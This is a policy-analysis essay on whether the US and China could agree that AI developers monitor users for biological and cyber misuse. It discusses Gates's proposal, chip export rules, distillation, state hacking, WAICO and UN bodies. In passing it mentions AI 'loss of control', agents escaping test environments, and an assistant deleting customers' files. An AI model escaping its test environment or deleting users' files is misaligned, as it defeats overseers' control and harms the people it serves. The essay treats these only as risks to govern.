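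In December, Gates expected little resistance from China, which is also hard to reconcile with his September comparison to the Cold War nuclear talks. Scott (2026), in *AI Global Governance Talks More Difficult Than Cold War Nuclear Negotiations*, reports that he warned a consensus on AI could be harder to reach than one on nuclear weapons.

### Why Gates wants Washington to go first

Gates's hope that China would restrict dangerous releases depends on the US doing so first. "The whole world would go along with that," he told Reuters in August. In December he told *The Economist* that the US should take the initiative because it is in the lead.

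This condition fits the middle row of the table better than the top one. It makes more sense if China is willing to take on the burden of monitoring but doesn't want to do so alone. If China had enough reason to monitor its models regardless of what the Americans did, it wouldn't need to wait for them. A simpler reason is political, since American diplomats can hardly ask Beijing for a law that Congress hasn't passed.

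By November Gates was blaming Washington for the lack of progress. He told the *Financial Times* summit that international efforts were stuck because there was little point in acting without the US, and wondered how many more bad incidents it would take to change the administration's mind. UDN's *蓋茲警告AI恐被製成生物武器*, a Taiwanese report on the same speech, adds that Trump had dismissed an attempt to write AI guidelines for the G20 as a globalist plot and preferred to let the industry regulate itself. Gates wanted the administration to set a common benchmark for companies' safeguards and monitoring, and to have third parties audit new models.

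Trump's remark about "joint guardrails" with Xi came about two weeks later, but it doesn't seem to have satisfied Gates. According to Τα Νέα, he was still hoping in early December that a series of incidents would wake the US up and get it to work with the makers of leading models around the world.

Gates had meanwhile tried to put his case to Xi directly. The two met in 2023, when Gates was the first foreign entrepreneur Xi received after the pandemic. In August his staff were trying to arrange another meeting during a trip to China, tentatively in November, and Gates said that Xi "might be surprised by how vehement I am". In mid-September, The Jerusalem Post's *Bill Gates* reported that he still hoped to meet Xi later in the year. As of early December, neither Gates nor the Chinese government appears to have announced that the meeting took place.

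Such a meeting might have shown whether Xi thinks monitoring is a small burden, which matters more to the argument than whether he fears terrorists. But Gates's proposal depends on the United States taking the first step, and as a private citizen he could not have offered Xi that.

### Sharing only what doesn't help a rival

A more cautious version of the case is that the two countries should cooperate only where the knowledge they share would be of little use against them. It leaves open whether both will require monitoring. Sun comes close to this view in Xiao and colleagues. He thinks secrecy, distrust and the difficulty of checking promises will prevent deep cooperation on nuclear weapons in the near term, and suggests that the two countries explore less sensitive areas.

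One way to find those areas is to ask whether a country would regret sharing knowledge if its rival put that knowledge to the worst possible use. Gates's proposals at the *Financial Times* summit give two contrasting examples. He wants large-scale testing of air, sewage and blood to catch new infections early. If American scientists found a strange influenza virus in a city's sewage and warned China, Chinese hospitals could prepare, and it's hard to see how Beijing could use the warning against the US, though it might be able to use the virus's full genetic sequence. He also wants countries to work together on repairing flaws in software. But if the US described a flaw so that a Chinese power company could protect itself, Chinese spies could use the description to attack any American company that hadn't installed the repair.

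Not all knowledge about monitoring is safe to share. Two developers could probably compare how they train reviewers, or when they call the police, without revealing much. Sharing an exact list of the biological questions that a classifier blocks is riskier, since anyone who stole it would have a guide to what is dangerous. Sharing general research on making models follow instructions more reliably is awkward because a more obedient model may refuse dangerous requests more consistently, but may also be a better product or military tool.

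Some of Sun's suggestions pass this test easily, such as common categories of risk and joint forecasting of infectious diseases. Others don't, such as sharing foundational algorithms to help poorer countries catch up, which many people in Washington would see as helping a competitor.

The cautious version would hold up even if monitoring were expensive, because neither government would have to require it. But it would also guarantee much less, since a Chinese developer could accept excellent American advice on reviewing suspicious requests and still not hire anyone to review them.

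## The case that rivalry will defeat an agreement

American skeptics start from the competition between the two countries rather than their shared dangers. Some oppose nearly any limit on American AI because they think China would use the delay to overtake the United States. Trump argued this in September 2026. Others would like an agreement eventually, but think the United States will get a good one only if it stays well ahead and keeps its best chips out of Chinese hands. Bessent and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lean toward this second view.

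### The fear of losing the lead

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Trump dismissed the idea the next day. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) quotes him as saying that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that AI needs some regulation but didn't say what kind, and he suggested that winning would help with the risks.

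On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". It was his third rejection of safety rules in three days, according to Scribner (2026), *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. In the same post he claimed that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*.

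The reasoning behind the slogan is somewhat persuasive. If leading in AI gives a country a decisive military and economic advantage, then limits that slow American companies but not Chinese ones would give that advantage to China. A joint agreement would have the same result if China signed it and cheated. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump on these grounds in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

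Whether the US would lose its lead by accepting limits depends on how long the lead is and what the limits are. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security at Anthropic, puts the lead at six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If the model came out six weeks late and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the delay would use up 15% to 23% of the lead Chhabra describes, and a few such delays would use up most of it.

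Monitoring users, by contrast, would be unlikely to delay a developer by six months, because the developer can keep training its next model while reviewers read flagged conversations with the current one. International Business Times Australia reports that Gates, who expects monitoring to be only a small burden, called Trump's slogan "fine".

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes the broader claim that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt. The essay starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power, which it equates with a lead of one to two years. Chhabra's estimate leaves less room for delay, so the essay's conclusion is more secure when applied to monitoring than to a slowdown.

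The benefit of winning the race is also in some doubt. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model leads to military domination when factories, energy and engineers matter too. Trump's slogan doesn't address these questions. A lead of a few months could be decisive if AI soon speeds up its own development, as Amodei thinks it has begun to do. If progress is steadier, the other country can reach the same point a few months later.

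By November Trump seemed to think that some limits were compatible with winning. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi on 19 November, he told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails, though they hadn't discussed what "minimal" meant. Monitoring could count either as a minimal guardrail or as strong regulation, which he still opposed.

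### Zuckerberg's separate objection

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also rejected the calls for a slowdown, but his reasons had little to do with China. He told NBC a few days before Gates's interview aired that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination". He argued that each laboratory should take the time it needs when it finds a problem, and that laboratories have "plenty of commercial incentive" to do so because people won't adopt AI they don't trust.

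This would be an argument against American rules even if China had no AI industry. It is most convincing for faults that customers notice, such as an assistant that deletes their files. It is less convincing for misuse, where the customer gets what he asked for and other people are harmed.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, faces the same commercial pressure as Zuckerberg but drew the opposite conclusion. Scripps News quotes him as saying that no amount of "American competitive pressure" should let capabilities get ahead of "alignment and monitoring".

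### Bargaining from ahead

In an interview on 20 November, Bessent described an understanding with Xi on military AI. He also said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The Straits Times reports that he saw no conflict between this competition and the understanding.

An American lead would help if defenders could use the better models to find and repair flaws before attackers found them. But it wouldn't stop anyone from using a Chinese model, and a hospital that installs repairs a year late gets little benefit from a nine-month lead. If Chinese developers monitored their models, they could catch attackers who use them. So even someone who shares Bessent's fear of Chinese models has a reason to want China to monitor them.

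Other supporters of a lead value it mainly as a way to get an agreement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose extending the lead to give the US more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. They also propose speeding up work on verification technology, so that governments that distrust each other can still make agreements. Anthropic argues in a policy paper about 2028 that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape its rules and norms.

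Amodei has set out this position at greatest length, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that the US should sell China no advanced chips, chip-making tools or data centers. He considers chips the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and thinks China is several years behind in mass-producing the best ones. He fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI to watch and control its own people and perhaps to conquer others. But he also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

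His September essay adds a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, then coordinate on standards and speed with other companies in democratic countries. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of checking compliance seriously. Any slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also asks for chip restrictions and protection against the theft and copying of American models, which would benefit his company commercially whether or not he is right about the danger.

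In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. He concludes that the US should be ready to threaten "throttling", which means holding China back unless it accepts a mutual deal. This threat works only if the US would stop throttling once China agreed. It isn't clear that the US could trade away Amodei's chip controls in the same way, because he wants them in place as long as China might use the chips to build what he fears.

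Seeking leverage may also produce more hostility. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for overlooking the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself for defense, its rival takes this for aggression and arms too, and both end up less safe. Chip controls fit this description fairly well, since Americans who support them see a precaution against a surveillance state, while Chinese officials see an attempt to keep their country poor and weak. Falcucci adds in a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger".

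These objections apply much more to a joint slowdown than to monitoring. Monitoring users barely changes how far behind a second-place country is, so China could require monitoring without accepting an American lead.

### The chip rules of 16 November

American export rules restricted the sale of the best AI chips to Chinese companies, but a company could often rent time on the same chips in another country's data center. The Commerce Department had advised that merely providing computing power didn't fall under the rules. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the department released a new rule to close this gap.

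The rule requires suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, with an exception for some American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

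China objected to the new US rule on AI chips within a day. Its commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures if the US persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Both ministries said the rule contradicted what the two sides had agreed.

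Chinese officials had some reason to feel misled, although no published text seems to forbid the US chip rule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. American officials complained in turn that China was sending fewer rare earth magnets than they expected. A large share of China's computing power is at stake. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented foreign data centers by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips.

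Those figures also bear on whether chip controls can preserve the US lead. In The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026), the journalist argues that the controls have failed. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate hearing that access to chips and chip-making tools was still the most important factor the US could control. If Chinese companies get so much of their computing power by renting and smuggling, the controls have serious gaps, but that could be a reason either to abandon the controls or to tighten them. The new rule may not last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that the department may be claiming more authority than Congress has given it.

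The rule puts Bessent in an awkward position. He is the senior American in the AI talks, and he also runs the Treasury, which directed the writing of the rule with the National Security Council. He is asking the Chinese side to exchange safety methods while cutting its access to computing power. Still, the dispute didn't stop Trump and Xi from meeting that week or discussing guardrails. It may have made the technical talks harder to arrange, but those had no announced date even before the rule came out.

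### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American developers object when competitors distill their models without permission. Chhabra says that leading Chinese developers distill American models and that the US lead would otherwise be closer to 18 months. His estimate implies that distillation has shortened the US lead by nine to twelve months, which is more than the lead he thinks remains. This is one company's estimate of how much its competitors have gained from it, and outsiders can't easily check how much of a model's ability came from copied answers rather than its developer's own research.

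In September Amodei asked for measures against unauthorized distillation, along with chip controls. The Chinese newspaper Global Times responded by calling his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto quotes the passage in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The response addressed the whole plan and didn't settle whether Chinese companies had copied anything.

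The dispute matters for monitoring because a provider catches distillers and terrorists with much the same tools. A distiller has to send a model many requests and save the answers. To detect this, the provider looks for unusual patterns in its logs and for accounts that seem to be linked. Anthropic already banned users in China before the dispute became this intense. Since September 2025 it has also banned Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world, so it has to check who its customers are in any case.

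The two countries could agree that their developers would warn each other about suspicious accounts. Chinese officials would be glad to hear from an American company that a group of accounts was asking about pathogens. But if the company reported accounts that were copying its model, the officials might conclude that the Americans were using a safety agreement to protect a business. Negotiators could avoid some of this suspicion by limiting the warnings to biological and cyber attacks.

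### State hacking and exemptions

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its Claude models in an espionage campaign, and attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attribution is the company's judgment, not a court's, and the Chinese government routinely denies sponsoring hacking and says it opposes all cyberattacks. Anthropic found the hackers by monitoring activity on its own service, the same way it would look for criminals. The case shows how such monitoring can affect a government directly.

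Gates assumes that a government wants developers to catch dangerous users, but a government that employs hackers wants developers to catch only other people's hackers. In a hypothetical case, a Chinese intelligence officer asks a Chinese model to find a way into a foreign hospital's network. The classifier flags the request, and a reviewer recognizes an attack and reports it to the authorities. They learn who the user is and tell the company to leave him alone, so the hospital is no safer even though every step of monitoring worked.

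A government can also avoid such embarrassments by running its own copy of a model on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor it. In either case, China could sincerely require strict monitoring of all other users. American officials would still see attacks coming from China and might reasonably doubt that the monitoring existed, especially since some hackers who work for a government also work for themselves.

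The United States would probably want an exemption too. Amodei writes that Anthropic provides AI to American intelligence and defense agencies, and he wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Those agencies would be very unlikely to let a company's reviewer suspend their accounts for hacking a foreign ministry. Amodei also wants limits on democratic governments, and regards domestic mass surveillance and propaganda as entirely illegitimate, but those limits would protect a democracy's own citizens more than a Chinese ministry. He justifies treating democracies and autocracies differently by arguing that democracies are less dangerous, but Beijing won't sign an agreement based on that argument.

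The two governments could still agree to monitor private users and leave their own intelligence services out of the deal. That would help against ransomware gangs but not against the attacks that American officials blame on the Chinese state.

Agreement on biology would be easier. Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, so neither can openly ask to develop one with AI. Government laboratories that work on vaccines would still need access to models that answer dangerous questions, but both countries could limit that access to named laboratories and keep records of it.

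### Arms agreements between enemies

The best reply to the skeptics is that worse enemies have made agreements about more dangerous things. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In May 1972 Richard Nixon signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Moscow while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The current disputes between the US and China over tariffs and chip rules are mild by comparison. Falcucci notes that Amodei himself cites SALT, and suggests that the US and China should likewise begin with a danger both of them recognize.

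SALT also counts against the idea that the US must be clearly ahead to get a deal. The agreement on offensive weapons let the Soviet Union keep more land-based missiles than the United States, although the Americans had more warheads. Moscow could present this as an agreement between equals, which is roughly what Salib thinks China would require.

The precedent is weaker for verifying that promises are kept. Satellites could count missile silos, so neither side had to take the other's word. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, argues that such counting and capping doesn't suit AI, a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy (NIPP, 2026). The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also find traditional arms control a poor fit for AI as capable as people,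 though they propose other arrangements. A monitoring agreement wouldn't have to cap anything, but it would require evidence that companies read their flagged conversations, which satellites can't provide.

Rivals can sign an agreement and then break it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years. Rivalry with the United States gave it a reason to cheat, and because the treaty had no inspections, the United States had no good way to find out.

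Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security company Gladstone AI, have interviewed arms control negotiators about a US–China treaty and think one won't happen as things stand. In Liron Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says the main obstacle is the need for Senate approval. He instead expects the two leaders to agree directly to halt AI development after an AI accident kills people, but says the technology to verify that China had stopped doesn't yet exist. A halt is a far larger demand than monitoring. The two governments could require their own companies to keep logs and review them without needing Senate approval for a treaty or waiting for an accident.

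## The Chinese government's case and the multilateral bodies it favours

The Chinese government also says it wants international rules on AI. It mainly objects to the United States and a few allies writing them, and since 2023 it has asked for all countries to help write them, with the United Nations at the center. Parts of its official documents come close to what Gates proposes. But the organizations Beijing promotes mostly offer training, technology and a place to talk, and none has an obvious way to make developers keep logs or to read those logs itself.

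### Beijing's own documents

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China (2025) submitted the text again two years later to a UN commission on science and technology. In it, the government asks countries to give development and security equal weight, to keep AI under human control, and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also wants countries to act together against terrorists and organized criminals who misuse AI. Almost three years after Xi's announcement, Gates cited roughly this concern on NBC as his reason for expecting China to want safeguards.

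However, the initiative places no duty on any particular developer, and a company could build a system it can monitor without ever checking the logs. The government was more specific in its Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It proposed that countries test AI for risks, share information about threats, and explore ways of tracing how people use AI services in order to prevent misuse. A traceable record of use is close to what Gates has in mind, but the government proposed only that countries explore tracing, and it set no deadline.

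Xi himself gave the conference's keynote in July 2026. In the *Forum* published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contained Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that he also called for new AI laws, technical systems for monitoring risks, and emergency procedures. She expects China to test models more heavily before release and to restrict what its companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thinks Chinese leaders saw the dangers of the underlying models as remote while China's models lagged, and began to discuss those dangers as the models approached the frontier.

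Arcesati also warns that Chinese officials use "control" to mean several things, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* explains that the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. So when Xi said in Shenzhen in November that AI must always stay under human control, he may have meant that agents must not escape their test environments, that chatbots must not criticize the Communist Party, or both.

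Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at Asia Society, took the narrower reading from the July conference. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written with Triolo and colleagues, he writes that contacts close to the regulators treat safety as security and control of information, and give rather little attention to biological or chemical misuse. He still thinks Beijing would be more receptive to proposals for stopping criminals and terrorists than to those about AI escaping human control. This fits the priorities of Gates, whose main worry is misuse.

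Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more impressed. He calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and thinks foreigners should now take China's safety researchers seriously. Both accounts rest partly on private conversations that outsiders can't check. They may both be right, since Triolo describes a growing community of specialists, while Graylin describes the priorities of the regulators and companies that would have to write and carry out a monitoring rule.

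### Sovereignty and the right to develop AI

Beijing wants each government to decide for itself how to regulate AI. That position is compatible with the first part of Gates's plan, because China could pass a monitoring law without giving up any sovereignty, but it is an obstacle to letting foreigners check whether Chinese companies obey the law.

Sovereignty would also let each government choose what counts as misuse. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that China's idea of "cyber sovereignty" means in practice that others must accept state control of information. If an international rule required countries to monitor "harmful" uses of AI without defining harm, a government could claim to comply while tracking only its critics. Limiting the rule to biological and cyber attacks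 would help prevent this too, though a government might still use the same logs for other purposes.

China's argument about development is more appealing to other countries. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that China, in a submission to the UN, called development a fundamental human right in the digital era and said that a few developed countries must not dictate the rules for AI. Monitoring could conflict with that right if providers spent little on it. A Californian company can confirm the identity of an American university far more easily than that of a small vaccine laboratory in Senegal. If the company refuses biology questions from customers it can't check, it deprives the Senegalese laboratory of a useful tool without preventing any attack. A rule that developing countries helped to write would be more likely to include a way for such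 laboratories to prove what they do.

China's insistence on the UN is somewhat at odds with its private talks with Washington. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar, tries to reconcile the two in Xiao and colleagues. He denies that cooperation would create a "G2", a world run by two powers, and suggests that the two countries reach an understanding and then take it to others. For example, they could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons, and bring it to the UN. The same sequence could work for monitoring, because nearly all the leading developers are in the two countries but attackers and victims could be anywhere.

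### Chips and the charge of hypocrisy

In the 2023 initiative, China also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that keep other countries from developing AI. Xiao Qian argues more mildly that treating too much technology as a security matter deepens mistrust. Chinese officials repeated the charge against the American chip rule of November 2026.

Graylin found in July that export controls and blacklists of Chinese companies had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance. Several people told him that the controls make AI less safe, because a developer short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly. This is partly right, since thorough testing of a frontier model means running it many times on the same chips that the developer needs for training and for paying customers. A chip shortage is a weaker excuse for not monitoring users, because the classifier used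 for monitoring is much smaller than the model itself. The argument also serves the commercial interests of companies that would want more chips regardless of the effect on safety.

Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering tighter controls on sending advanced AI models abroad, as Graylin and colleagues recount. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing their models, so the plan may be narrower than it sounds, or officials may disagree about it. If Beijing adopts such controls, it will have trouble arguing that security is only a pretext for Washington's chip restrictions.

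### What WAICO is and what it can do

China's main institutional project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization, based in Shanghai, that promotes cooperation and keeps AI "beneficial, safe and fair". It follows the purposes of the UN Charter but operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

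Eight more countries joined soon afterward, for a total of 37. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but not the United States or any other major Western democracy. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

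The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists WAICO's priorities as building members' AI skills, matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional telecommunications body of former Soviet states, gives WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source AI.

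None of these summaries mentions safety testing, user monitoring or incident reporting. The agreement itself may still cover them, but if WAICO could inspect developers, its founders would probably have advertised it. A draft published in Kazakhstan before the signing did cover "safe development", though only for civilian purposes, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. PolicyCN cites a Chinese research institute that gives WAICO a role in coordinating how countries classify the risks of large models. This is the closest any description comes to a safety function, but each government would still decide what a company must do about a model in the riskiest class.

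So far the concrete promises concern training. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centers with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), thinks WAICO mostly groups together projects that China already runs with individual countries, and says little is known about its funding. She thinks it could improve safety if it encourages stricter testing of the Chinese models its members use.

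Few of WAICO's members have AI developers of their own, but they could also encourage monitoring as customers. Suppose Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa agreed to buy hosted AI services for their hospitals only from providers that keep logs and review suspicious requests. A Chinese company would have a good reason to comply, because Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, according to Graylin. An American company that wanted the same contracts would also have to comply, even though its government had never joined WAICO.

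WAICO's support for open-source AI works against this plan, since a hospital that runs an open-weight model itself has no provider to make demands of. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted by CEIAS, sees the spread of such models as central to China's strategy, because countries that can't afford the best American services will adopt Chinese models instead. If she is right, Beijing is unlikely to let WAICO adopt a rule that makes those models harder to obtain.

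### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created two bodies for non-military AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and write an annual report on existing research. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all UN members.

The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the WAICO ceremony. According to Graylin, Guterres used it to promote a global fund that would help poorer countries pay for AI skills, data and computing power. He also said more than 20 countries had nominated centers for a training network. The meeting adopted no binding rules.

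More than 1,500 governments and organizations sent in written views. Most groups outside government put safety first, while governments put building up their own abilities first. That is a problem for anyone who hopes the UN will lead on monitoring, because the governments that would have to vote for a rule are mainly worried about being left without AI. Many of them probably see terrorists' use of chatbots as a remote problem by comparison.

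WAICO and the UN track therefore offer developing countries much the same things. Graylin considers two explanations for this overlap. China may want to set standards and make countries dependent on its technology before the UN can act, or it may just be adding resources to work the UN has already endorsed. He thinks China intends the first, but that WAICO will in practice do the second. He recommends that Western countries send observers to WAICO and help write its testing standards.

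### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced models, have the most relevant skills. Ten governments and blocs, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China, formed an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have since run joint tests.

China introduced its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, call its appearance a pivotal moment for how China governs frontier AI, though they expect it to face serious obstacles at home. Triolo describes the association as a network of organizations; it isn't an office with its own testers. Triolo says much of the technical work happens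 at places such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, while researchers at Tsinghua University and other Beijing institutes work on which risks to test for. The early leaders included a vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an influential state-linked research institute, but DigiChina could only guess at each person's role.

The Shanghai laboratory is probably the strongest candidate to exchange testing methods with the Americans. It trains large models, so its staff know how to examine one from the inside, and it runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares models on hundreds of tests. But it competes with the companies whose models it might judge. Triolo finds little public evidence that it can legally demand a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that a bad result would block the release.

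American testers have a similar weakness, because companies submit their models voluntarily. If specialists from the two countries met next month, they could usefully compare methods, but neither side could promise that its country's developers would hand over a model, let alone records of how people use it.

### Washington's objections and its alternative

The Trump administration objects to international control of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejects attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. A year later, ITHome reported, Trump also dismissed AI guidelines for the G20, a group of large economies that includes China. The United States chairs the G20 in 2026, so he is well placed to keep such guidelines off the agenda at the Miami summit.

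G20 guidelines would have been voluntary, but they might still have been useful, because both presidents attend and the other members include India, Japan, Brazil and several European countries whose companies buy American and Chinese AI. If the guidelines had included a sentence about keeping records of dangerous use, Gates could have held both governments to it.

The US administration prefers partnerships it leads. The main one is Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. According to Financial Express, Reuters reported on 14 August that Washington was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they couldn't belong to both Pax Silica and the Chinese framework. American officials want supply partners they can trust as competition with China grows.

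Kazakhstan would have an especially hard choice. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed up to Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. Astana Hub announced that a Kazakh AI center had also joined a global training network at a ceremony in Geneva. The network appears to be the one Guterres promoted. Joining all of these groups is sensible for a country without a leading developer, since one offers chips and another offers training.

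Forcing countries to choose between the two groups would make a common monitoring rule less likely. If an attacker in a country that belonged only to the Chinese group used an American model over the internet, the American provider might need help from local police who had no arrangement with the United States. Membership in both groups at least gives officials contacts on both sides.

Pax Silica has one advantage over WAICO, which is that it deals with things AI companies can't do without. Its members could agree to supply advanced chips only to data centers whose operators require logs and reviews from the developers they host, though there is no sign that they plan to. Kazakhstan signed a related statement, the AI Opportunity Partnership, on the same trip to Washington, and the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* says that it favors "pro-innovation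 regulation". A chip-supply condition also wouldn't affect models that run on China's own chips.

### Which body could carry a monitoring rule

To make a monitoring rule work, an international body would need both the United States and China as members, or the rule would miss half of the leading developers. It would also need technical staff who can tell whether a classifier works. Finally, it would need to be able to ask developers or governments for information and have some reason to expect an answer.

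| Body | Do both countries belong? | Technical staff | Can it ask for information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | No, only China | None announced | No such power in the published summaries |
| UN scientific panel | It reports to all UN members | 40 experts, who review existing research | It can't compel an answer |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | None of its own | No |
| International network of safety institutes | The US was a founding member; China was not | Yes, in the national institutes | Only through each member's arrangements with developers |
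| China AI Safety and Development Association | No, only China | Yes, in its member organizations | No public evidence that it can |
| G20 | Yes | No permanent staff | Members answer if they wish |
| Pax Silica | No, only the US | None announced for testing AI models | None announced for AI models |

No body meets all three conditions. The UN bodies and the G20 have the right members but can't examine a company's monitoring, and the institutes that could examine it belong to two separate groups. It would probably be easier to connect those groups than to give the UN a technical inspectorate, which Washington would oppose and Beijing might see as an intrusion. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai did express unprompted support for an international standard for safety tests, modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But a government can endorse a standard while keeping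 inspectors out.

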